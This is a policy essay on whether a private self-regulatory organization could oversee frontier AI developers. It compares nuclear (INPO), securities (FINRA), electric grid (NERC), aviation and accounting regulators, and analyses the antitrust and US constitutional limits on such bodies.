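INPO showed its influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From late 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including workers asleep on the job, and they kept pressing when the owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel that INPO had assembled called the company's recovery plan seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

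Joseph Rees, a political scientist, gave the best-known explanation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, the utilities understood that an accident at any plant could end public support for all of them, so each had a stake in how its peers behaved. INPO turned this into shared norms of professional responsibility, which executives enforced by shaming careless colleagues. The threat of NRC intervention also mattered. INPO keeps its assessments confidential but notifies the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

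The oil spill commission credited INPO with helping to improve safety, including a significant drop in automatic emergency shutdowns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls nuclear power "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation." It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every utility joined and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO's inspections also missed years of damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the NRC's. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

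### Would AI developers do the same?

AI developers share some of the fear that united the utilities, because one company's accident can cause trouble for the others. Baker Botts describes growing pressure from federal agencies after a series of security breaches by AI agents, including the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies.

Rival developers can test one another's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed in the summer of 2025. Each ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results, including unflattering ones. Before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. The exchange was voluntary, and neither company could make the other fix anything.

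The rest of INPO's system would be harder to copy, because utilities rarely competed for customers, while Halden's inspectors would work for its rivals. If they graded Halden harshly, it might suspect them of trying to delay its next model, and it could retaliate when it inspected theirs. To avoid this, companies might give one another good grades, which is easier to arrange among five companies than among 26. Thomas expects members to want their rivals scrutinized, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. That would give at least one company a reason to demand enforcement, but only until it faced scrutiny itself.

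The utilities also needed government permission to operate. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists this among the parallels the commission drew between nuclear power and offshore oil. American AI developers do not need a license and can do business without an insurer that reads their safety grades. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, cites other differences that scholars have raised, including opaque models, closely guarded company information, and safety goals that may be unclear. AI developers still disagree about what makes a model safe, whereas nuclear inspectors know what a well-run control room looks like.

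INPO is therefore a better model for a second layer of inspection than for the main regulator. One part of the model that could carry over is the committee Thomas proposes, which would include safety officers from every developer and have direct access to the SRO's board. Officers who signed off on tests would need a license from the SRO, so they would have a professional standing to protect outside their own companies.

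### Collusion and the antitrust exemption

When rivals meet to agree on safety, they may also agree not to compete. American antitrust law treats agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the motive. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors by their effect on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Developers who told one another about a new way to defeat safeguards would face little antitrust risk, but an agreement not to release more capable models until spring would look much more like a limit on output.

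In September 2026 Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. By October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

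Officials from both parties doubted that companies needed an antitrust exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off." Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department's current antitrust chief offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Mondaq cites a 2014 federal statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but notes that the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

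*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled antitrust experts in November. Almost none wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. One thought that even weighing safety against lost competition might conflict with a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, and the Court rejected its defense that low bids led to unsafe buildings. If that expert is right, companies could not defend a joint slowdown in AI development in court by proving that it made people safer. This is the best argument for legislation if a slowdown is ever needed.

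Government supervision can also protect a board from antitrust law, and how much supervision it needs depends on who its members are. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but most of its members were practicing dentists, and the Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A federal SRO's immunity would depend on what Congress wrote into its statute, but the same reasoning favors a board with an independent majority and an agency that reviews its rules. The White House Accord has neither. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, and no agency has to approve what they decide.

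### Charges of self-interest

In both Washington and Sacramento, critics have accused the people proposing the regulator of expecting to gain from it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) notes that Fathom sponsored SB 813 and also wanted to be a certifier under it. Three civil society groups questioned whether anyone in the country except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. They also said the state had to designate at least one applicant. If they were right on both points, Fathom might have won the job by default.

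The committee's analysis does not include a direct reply from Fathom. The academics and experts who backed the bill argued that independent experts would write the standards and still answer to government leaders. McNerney also agreed to conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers. Fathom was still sponsoring the bill in January 2026, after McNerney had removed the legal protection that made a certificate valuable. This suggests Fathom wanted more than a market for certificates, though state recognition would still be worth having. SB 813 as enacted requires an IVO to be independent of the companies it assesses, but not of the groups that promoted the law.

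Critics make a similar charge against developers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei replied that California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic had supported, spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In 2026 Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed waiver part of a series of efforts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse."

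The bills' texts partly support Amodei's side. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backs, would put its heaviest duties on the largest companies, almost certainly including OpenAI. A company trying to keep out small competitors would more likely want the opposite. But the original bill would also have given OpenAI the limits on state laws that it wanted. OpenAI's response to Rep. Trahan's new version, which drops those limits, will be better evidence of what it wanted from the bill.

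## How the state can control a private regulator

If a private regulator's board fills up with insiders, or its tests go out of date, the supervising agency should notice and correct the problem. Existing laws and AI proposals give supervisors about nine powers for this, from deciding who may regulate to shutting a regulator down. Each power depends on information and staff that the agency may not have.

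### Entry and renewal

A government agency first sets the criteria a private regulator must meet to be certified. After Congress made grid standards mandatory, FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) gave any organization about two months to apply. Applicants had to show that they could write and enforce standards, and that their own rules kept them independent of the power companies and gave accused companies a fair process. For securities, the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations* also requires an association to have enough members, spread widely enough, to do its work.

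Officials need enough technical knowledge to judge whether an applicant can do what its application says, and even then they are relying on promises. High standards can also leave only one candidate. NERC had run the voluntary standards for the power grid for decades when FERC invited applications, so a newcomer had little chance. Fathom estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organizations could qualify under SB 813, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

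A fixed term means the regulator has to make a case for staying, rather than the agency having to build a case for removing it. The agency still needs a record of the regulator's performance and a rival willing to take over, or renewal becomes a formality. Gujarat's auditors falsified readings even though they had to renew their certification every two years.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) periodically reviews the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) instead of certifying it for a fixed term. NERC had to assess its own performance after three years and must now do so every five. FERC invites public comment before deciding whether NERC still meets the certification criteria. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves NERC Assessment, Seeks Comment on IBR Standards* reports that NERC passed the latest review. Because each review starts from NERC's own assessment, outsiders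 have to identify anything it omits.

### Approving, rewriting and demanding rules

Officials reviewing a proposed rule have to notice what it leaves out, which is harder than finding errors in its text. They also have to work quickly, because supervisors can face deadlines. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, a FINRA proposal counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline, so a bad rule can be approved because the SEC has too few staff to review it in time.

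The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, but it must publish the new text with its reasons and hear objections in person as well as in writing. Rewriting a rule takes more expertise than approving one, because the agency has to write a rule that works.

FERC gives "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but does not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. An AI supervisor could likewise accept an SRO's judgment about how to test a model for biological risks, but decide for itself whether a testing rule would needlessly shut out companies that release open-weight models. It would need economists and lawyers for that decision, and they are easier to hire than frontier AI engineers.

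The state's power to approve rules doesn't help when the private regulator proposes none. Thomas expects an SRO without outside pressure to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject by a set date, and it used this power in *Order No. 912* (2025) to demand new or modified standards. In 2006 FERC also claimed the power to act against NERC for disobeying such an order, so Thomas goes slightly too far in saying that FERC cannot punish an inadequate response. It would still be hard for FERC to treat a weak draft submitted on time as disobedience.

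Thomas would let the AI supervisor set a deadline and impose its own rule if the SRO failed to respond adequately. The threat is credible only if the agency has people who can write the rule and is willing to act. FERC, for example, did not order a winter standard after the 2011 blackouts. To stop a politicized agency from taking over the drafting, Thomas would limit its changes to subjects listed in the law, require it to give reasons and allow appeals to the courts.

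### Control of the budget

NERC files its budget, including the budgets of its regional bodies, with FERC 130 days before the year begins. FERC can accept, reject or change it and must decide at least 60 days before the year begins. The SEC has less control over FINRA's income, though it can suspend a new fee within 60 days of FINRA filing it.

Officials need to know what good regulation costs, or they will approve whatever budget the regulator requests. Cutting that budget is a poor punishment because it leaves fewer people to inspect companies. A hostile administration could also use budget cuts to cripple a regulator without repealing any law, so Thomas wants the statute to set a minimum budget.

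FERC can also forbid NERC to earn money in ways that conflict with its job. SB 813 doesn't explicitly give California's agency this power.

### Inspecting the regulator and repeating its work

A dedicated SEC unit oversees FINRA. It started 21 inspections of FINRA's operations in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024). The unit also checks individual FINRA examinations. If SEC staff visit a brokerage and find problems that FINRA may have missed, they can alert the unit, which reviews FINRA's work on that firm.

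The SEC's oversight of FINRA took a long time to develop. InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight* quotes an early GAO finding that the SEC had done "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay. Financial Planning's *Watchdog finds deficiencies in SEC's examinations of FINRA* reports that by 2021 the SEC had reviewed FINRA at least 69 times in three years, but GAO found that it lacked data on what the reviews achieved. The SEC then began grading its findings by importance and setting goals. One goal was for FINRA to fix serious problems on time, but the SEC couldn't evaluate it for 2023 because no finding that year was serious enough to count.

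That could mean FINRA was doing well or that the inspectors were missing the serious problems. Outsiders can't tell which, because the SEC considers the findings sensitive and GAO left them out of its public report. SEC officials told GAO that limited resources affect how many reviews they do.

Re-testing is a stronger check because it shows whether the regulator reached the right answer, not just whether it followed its procedures. State inspectors did this when they revisited hospitals that private accreditors had passed. Re-testing is also the most demanding check, because the agency must be able to do the regulator's job itself. It fails if companies know which cases the agency will choose and prepare only those. With five frontier developers, choosing a secret sample would be difficult, but the agency might be able to re-test every major model if it had a team like CAISI's and enough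 time.

### Acting against companies directly

The SEC can suspend or expel a brokerage without waiting for FINRA, and FERC can investigate and fine a power company. A lenient private regulator therefore risks embarrassment if the government punishes a company it let off. To use these powers, a government agency needs its own investigators and sources of information. FERC, for example, has a confidential hotline that employees of NERC and its regional bodies can use to report their employers' failures.

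Thomas would have the agency pursue only major violations. This saves money, but the agency could lose its independent view of the industry if the SRO brought it every case. When two regulators have overlapping powers, each may also assume the other is looking into a problem.

The table compares these powers in four systems.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | Attorney General, SB 813 in March 2025 | California agency, SB 813 as enacted |
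|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Must register an applicant that meets the legal requirements | May certify one applicant | Judges plan, staff and independence; must pick at least one | Writes its own criteria, with four minimum topics |
| Fixed term | No | No, but a review every five years | Three years | No |
| Rules | Approves and can rewrite | Approves or sends back | Accepts or rejects the plan, with no changes | IVOs make no rules; agency sees their proposed methods |
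| Deadline for a new rule | Can write the rule itself | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Budget | Can suspend new fees | Approves or changes it every year | No | No |
| Inspection | Regular | Audits when it chooses | Annual report and the MRO's audit of itself | Annual report |
| Re-testing | Reviews some FINRA examinations | Can audit the regional bodies' work | None provided | None provided |
| Acting against companies | Yes | Yes | None in the bill | None in the act |
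| Suspension or removal | Both, plus limits on activities and removal of officers | Both, plus fines | Removal on five grounds | Both, under procedures it must write |

California's agency will have trouble using even the powers it has. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, the agency can remove an IVO for misrepresentations in audit reports, but the law doesn't require IVOs to send it those reports. The law also doesn't expressly let the agency demand the parts of an annual report that an IVO has blacked out. The agency could fix both problems by requiring IVOs to give it access as a condition of designation. Otherwise it will depend largely on complaints, including those it receives under AB 1405.

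### Why revocation is a weak threat

Revoking a regulator's authority hurts the regulator, but it can also leave nobody to do the work. GAO's *Securities Regulation* notes that FINRA is the only national association for brokers. If the SEC revoked its registration, its members would have no other association to join. FINRA knows this, so the threat of revocation does little to influence it.

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and two licensed verifiers can each assess 12. If the government removes one verifier, eight models will have to be delayed or released unchecked. Officials would therefore probably be tempted to overlook a serious failure by either verifier, and the FRONTIER Act's rule on mandatory revocation could increase that temptation. If six verifiers could each assess four models instead, the total capacity would still be 24, but the government could remove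 any one of them and the rest could assess all 20.

Fines are one substitute for decertification, but a nonprofit regulator may have to recover the money from its funders. FERC decided that NERC could do this, so electricity customers would ultimately pay for NERC's mistake. FERC expected to use fines only in extraordinary circumstances. It also rejected fines on individual board members, since they could deter good candidates, and preferred to remove members for good cause. The SEC can likewise remove a FINRA officer or director who fails without good reason to enforce the rules. Removal puts pressure on the people responsible and keeps the organization running.

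An agency can also require a regulator to change how it works. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted many leading Nasdaq stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police the dealers and had let them influence it too much. It censured NASD, which agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and give outsiders at least half the seats on its board. The settlement changed NASD far more than an empty threat to close it would have, but the SEC acted only after the two economists had reported the problem.

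Smaller steps can also work. A supervisor can suspend a regulator's authority over one kind of test and do that test itself, or require a regulator to hand its records to a successor. *Changes to an Electric Reliability Organization Rule or Regional Entity Rule* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) lets FERC propose changes to NERC's bylaws. Each step requires the supervisor to understand the regulator's work well enough to know what has gone wrong.

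### How the FAA lost track of Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long used manufacturers' employees to do some of the work of certifying aircraft. For decades the FAA chose these employees, and they reported to its engineers even though the manufacturer paid them. In 2005 it created a system that let a company run its own certification unit. Boeing's unit began work in 2009, and Boeing managers chose and supervised its members.

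By the time of the MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45. The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA lacked a sound way to decide how many people it needed for this oversight. In October 2018, Congress increased delegation by requiring the FAA to hand over fully the functions that a company's approved manual covered, unless the agency found a safety reason to limit them.

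The MAX was an update of the 737 with larger engines farther forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The original version could move the plane's horizontal tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The software could activate repeatedly and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

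The inspector general found that the FAA at first kept most of the certification plans for the MAX but had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing by November 2016. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing had not given them documents explaining the change. Because Boeing deceived the FAA about MCAS, the agency's report on pilot training also omitted the system.

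In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and he considered the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees with delegated FAA duties knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents in the certification unit said they had felt undue pressure.

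The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA sent pilots emergency instructions but let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software, even though the agency estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the plane before the FAA did on March 13.

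Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's certification unit and assign FAA advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who interfere with a unit member can be fined. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind certain critical systems before it delegates decisions about those systems.

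The law did not end the FAA's oversight problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing's production had contributed. The FAA limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month. Since 2019, the FAA had also issued the final safety certificate for each new MAX itself, and it let Boeing resume some of that work only in September 2025. Taking back one task and returning it gradually was a more practical sanction than closing Boeing's certification unit.

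Boeing's unit was part of the company it checked, so it was more like a developer testing its own model than an independent SRO. But an independent body can also fail to pass on what it knows. The more of the work it does, the fewer people at the agency will know enough to ask the right questions.

### Britain abandons its self-regulators

Britain's Financial Services Act of 1986 made it a crime to run an investment business without authorization. Most firms got authorization by joining one of five self-regulatory organizations, which covered fields such as securities trading, fund management and life insurance. The Securities and Investments Board, a private company to which the government had transferred its powers, recognized these organizations and could go to court or withdraw recognition if they fell short. But withdrawing recognition could have left hundreds or thousands of firms without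 authorization.

The system took effect in 1988, and two scandals soon followed. After the publisher Robert Maxwell died in 1991, it emerged that he had taken more than £400 million from his companies' pension funds. The organization for fund managers had authorized firms that handled the money. Insurers and advisers had meanwhile persuaded many people to leave good workplace pensions for worse private ones, and the industry eventually paid about £12 billion in compensation. In 1993 the Board's chairman, Andrew Large, recommended keeping both layers but having the Board supervise the organizations more closely.

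In May 1997, Gordon Brown, the finance minister in the new Labour government, announced that one regulator would take over the organizations' work, along with the supervision of banks. The Board became the Financial Services Authority, and most of the organizations' staff moved to it in 1998. They kept doing their old jobs under contract until a new law took full effect in December 2001.

This solved the problem that makes revocation difficult, because the state removed the industry's control but kept the workers. However, it took more than four years and required a supervisor already able to absorb the staff. The new Authority was still a company funded by the firms it regulated, but the Treasury appointed its board. Firmer public control did not guarantee good supervision. The Authority supervised the bank Northern Rock poorly before the bank's collapse in 2007, and the government abolished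 the Authority in 2013.

### American accountants lose the job of regulating themselves

Until 2002 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the standards for auditing public companies, and the large audit firms reviewed one another's work every three years. The SEC had the legal power to step in but mostly left the profession alone. A Public Oversight Board with members from outside the profession oversaw the reviews, but the Institute paid for the board. In 2000, when the SEC asked the board to examine whether the big firms were complying with independence rules, the profession's representatives refused to pay for the work.

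In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, another large accounting firm, Deloitte, gave Andersen a favorable peer review. In January 2002 the SEC's chairman proposed a new private regulator without consulting the Public Oversight Board, and the board voted to disband. Congress was still debating reform in June when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars in false accounting. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

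The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the regulation of public company audits from the accounting profession to a new private body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. Public companies pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms can't withhold the money.

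The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year, making the kind of judgment that peer reviewers used to make. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits they examined. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so this figure does not represent all audits, but it is hard to reconcile with the mostly favorable reviews that firms had given one another. The inspections have also had failures. Between 2015 and 2017, employees of the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, some from a PCAOB employee who hoped to be hired there, and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019.

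## Constitutional limits on private regulators in the United States

A supervisor's powers over a private regulator also determine whether the arrangement is legal. The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, executive power to the president and judicial power to the federal courts. None of them may give that power to an unsupervised private body. Lawyers call this rule the private nondelegation doctrine. It also draws on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without due process of law.

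### Two cases about coal

*The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces the doctrine's basic outline to two Supreme Court decisions. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a federal law that let the largest coal producers and the mine workers in their districts negotiate wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because private businesses were regulating their own competitors.

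Congress then amended the law to let regional boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. Although producers still did much of the drafting, the Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

Courts still mainly ask whether a private body's rule needs the government's approval to take effect and whether the agency can change a rule it dislikes. The Supreme Court applied this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that telecommunications companies must pay into to subsidize phone and internet service. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the companies' contributions. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and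 can revise its figures. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court answered that it was enough that the agency's approval was required, "regardless of how freely given."

This standard is easy to meet. An AI agency with hardly any engineers could approve everything an SRO sent it and probably satisfy the Court, even though it would be supervising badly. But Congress should be careful about copying the securities law under which a FINRA proposal counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline. A challenger could argue that the agency never actually approved such a rule.

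### Horse racing

The closest test of a private AI regulator's powers is a dispute over the regulation of horse racing. In 2020 Congress followed the model used for securities and recognized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, as the body that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Four of its nine governors come from the industry, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it.

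The FTC originally had to approve any Authority rule that was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's choice, according to *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit had held that the Authority's rulemaking was unconstitutional because the FTC lacked this power. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, much as the SEC can with FINRA's. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, now agree that this change solved the constitutional problem with the rulemaking.

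Federal appeals courts disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's power to investigate, search, fine and sue, because the law let it do all of this without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a penalty afterward, but the penalty takes effect at once unless the FTC or its administrative judge suspends it. In one case the court described, investigators searched a woman's barn and her mother's car, and the Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She settled, so the FTC never decided whether the penalty was right. The court compared the Authority to a club of car enthusiasts who pull over speeders and write tickets, and said the club would be enforcing the speed limit even if the police could later cancel the tickets.

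The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can review every penalty from scratch and write rules that limit the Authority's investigations. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) illustrates this review with a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse during a race. If the Authority finds a violation after watching a video, the FTC's judge can watch the same video and decide again. The department argues that the Authority has, in practice, only made a recommendation.

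The challengers attacked the whole law instead of a particular penalty, so the government needs to show only that some uses of the law are constitutional. Since December 2025, the FTC has also required the Authority to get FTC approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a suit. The Authority says it has never done either.

The Sixth Circuit's ruling fits *Consumers' Research* better, because the Supreme Court there relied partly on the FCC's power to review the nonprofit's actions from scratch. But *Consumers' Research* was about calculating a charge, not about a search or a ban. The Fifth Circuit more accurately describes what happens to someone who settles, because the government never makes the decision that is supposed to make the penalty lawful.

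The Supreme Court let the Authority keep enforcing its rules in October 2024 while an earlier version of the Fifth Circuit's decision was on appeal. The losing parties on both sides have asked the Court to settle the question, and the federal government wants it to hear the Fifth Circuit case. The requests were still pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Expelling a broker

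FINRA has faced a similar challenge. In 2022 it sanctioned a brokerage, Alpine Securities, and ordered it to stop breaking FINRA's rules. Alpine sued after FINRA concluded that it had disobeyed the order and moved to expel the firm through an expedited process, in which the expulsion would take effect before the SEC had reviewed it.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case in full or the time to ask for a review had run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. The court found that Alpine would probably win its claim that expulsion before SEC review violates the private nondelegation doctrine. The three judges agreed on this but split two to one over FINRA's wider authority, and the majority did not decide whether FINRA's officials had been properly appointed (Sidley's *Securities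 Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024)). The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

FINRA can therefore keep working much as before, but it must allow SEC review before an expulsion takes effect. The ruling is preliminary and covers a single sanction. Its logic would probably extend to other penalties that a later appeal can't undo, possibly including an order to withdraw an AI model.

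### Whose officers are they?

The Constitution also limits who can hold federal power. Anyone who occupies a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority is an "officer of the United States." Usually, the president must nominate officers and the Senate must confirm them. The governors of FINRA and the Horseracing Authority have not gone through this process, so they can lawfully hold their jobs only if they are not officers.

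The constitutional limits on a private regulator depend heavily on whether it is part of the government, and Congress can't settle that by calling it private. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad, the Supreme Court considered that Congress had created the corporation by law to pursue government goals and had kept permanent authority for the government to appoint most of its directors. In a 2015 Amtrak case, the Court also considered how closely the government controlled the railroad's operations and budget. The Fifth Circuit used the 1995 test to find that the Horseracing Authority is private, so the rules on appointing officers don't apply to its directors.

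More government control helps an SRO survive a nondelegation challenge, but too much could make it part of the government. For example, the SEC appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. When the Supreme Court considered that board in 2010, both sides accepted that it was part of the government, and the Court struck down the law's limits on removing its members.

Thomas's design mostly avoids the problem, because the supervising agency could veto new governors but not choose them. The main remaining risk is the founding board, since Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent governors in the statute. This would probably pass the 1995 test, because a single round of appointments is not permanent control. Congress could lower the risk by recognizing an existing nonprofit, as it did with the Horseracing Authority.

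### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from being fired over policy. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such protection for the heads of some agencies (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court's reasoning covers the leaders of any agency that exercises executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices that do not necessarily have such power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

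Any agency likely to supervise an AI regulator, whether the SEC or a new Commerce Department office, will therefore answer to the president. That is why Thomas relies on the SRO's private board for independence.

He is only partly right, because the nondelegation cases require the supervising agency to have final authority. A president who can't fire the board can still direct the agency to reject or rewrite the board's rules or overturn its penalties. The board's protection would matter most for decisions that don't need the agency's approval, such as keeping experienced staff through a change of president or refusing to propose a rule it thought unsafe. Thomas would also require the agency to explain its changes and defend them in court, which would make political interference slower and easier to see. But the agency could still weaken safety rules if it followed the procedure.

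Thomas's argument also helps opponents. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove subordinates who use his power. If a court decided that the SRO's governors were using that power when they punished a developer, the protection from removal that Thomas values would count against the whole design.

### The Washington Legal Foundation's objection

Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that there can't be a FINRA for AI because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise. He says FINRA examines firms, enforces federal law and writes regulations, yet nobody doing this work has been appointed as the Constitution requires. In his view, the appointment rules stop a president from filling the government with cronies while keeping officials answerable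 to him, and Congress can't avoid these rules by giving the work to a nonprofit. As he puts it, "the presidency can't be privatized." The foundation made the same argument about FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

Morgan also complains that FINRA doesn't give brokers the full protection of the Bill of Rights. This is because FINRA is treated as private, and those rights mostly restrain the government. An AI developer might likewise have fewer rights when a private examiner questions it than when a federal agent does.

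The best reply to the appointments objection is that the appointment rules apply to federal officers, and current precedent doesn't make the leaders of a private body federal officers just because they help carry out a federal law. Even the Fifth Circuit, which struck down the Horseracing Authority's enforcement powers, rejected the appointments claim. No court has accepted the objection against FINRA in a ruling that still stands. The Justice Department also argues in its brief that if a private body's findings are really recommendations, the officials who accept or reject them exercise the federal power, and those officials can be properly appointed.

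This reply is strong for rules, which the SEC must approve. It is weaker for examinations and fines, because FINRA's staff decide whom to investigate and most cases end in a settlement. Morgan could also win if the Supreme Court moved away from its 1995 test. Congress could protect an AI regulator against much of this risk by requiring a Senate-confirmed official to approve serious penalties before they took effect. This would slow enforcement, but with only a handful of developers there would be few serious cases.

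### A compulsory federal SRO

A compulsory SRO would raise all of these questions, since developers could not legally refuse its rules. Under Thomas's plan, the agency could reject or replace the SRO's rules, so its rulemaking would probably be constitutional. But the plan limits which subjects the agency's edits may cover. Texas argued that the FTC's power to change horse racing rules was too narrow, and the Fifth Circuit disagreed partly because the FTC could change rules to serve any of the law's purposes. If an AI statute kept the agency from changing some of the SRO's rules, those rules would be open to the challenge that succeeded in 2022.

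NERC's arrangement, which Google cites as a model, is less certain to be constitutional because FERC can't rewrite a standard. *Consumers' Research* suggests that the power to withhold approval is enough, but Thomas notes that some courts have indicated an agency must also be able to edit the rules. An AI bill that gives the agency both powers would avoid the question.

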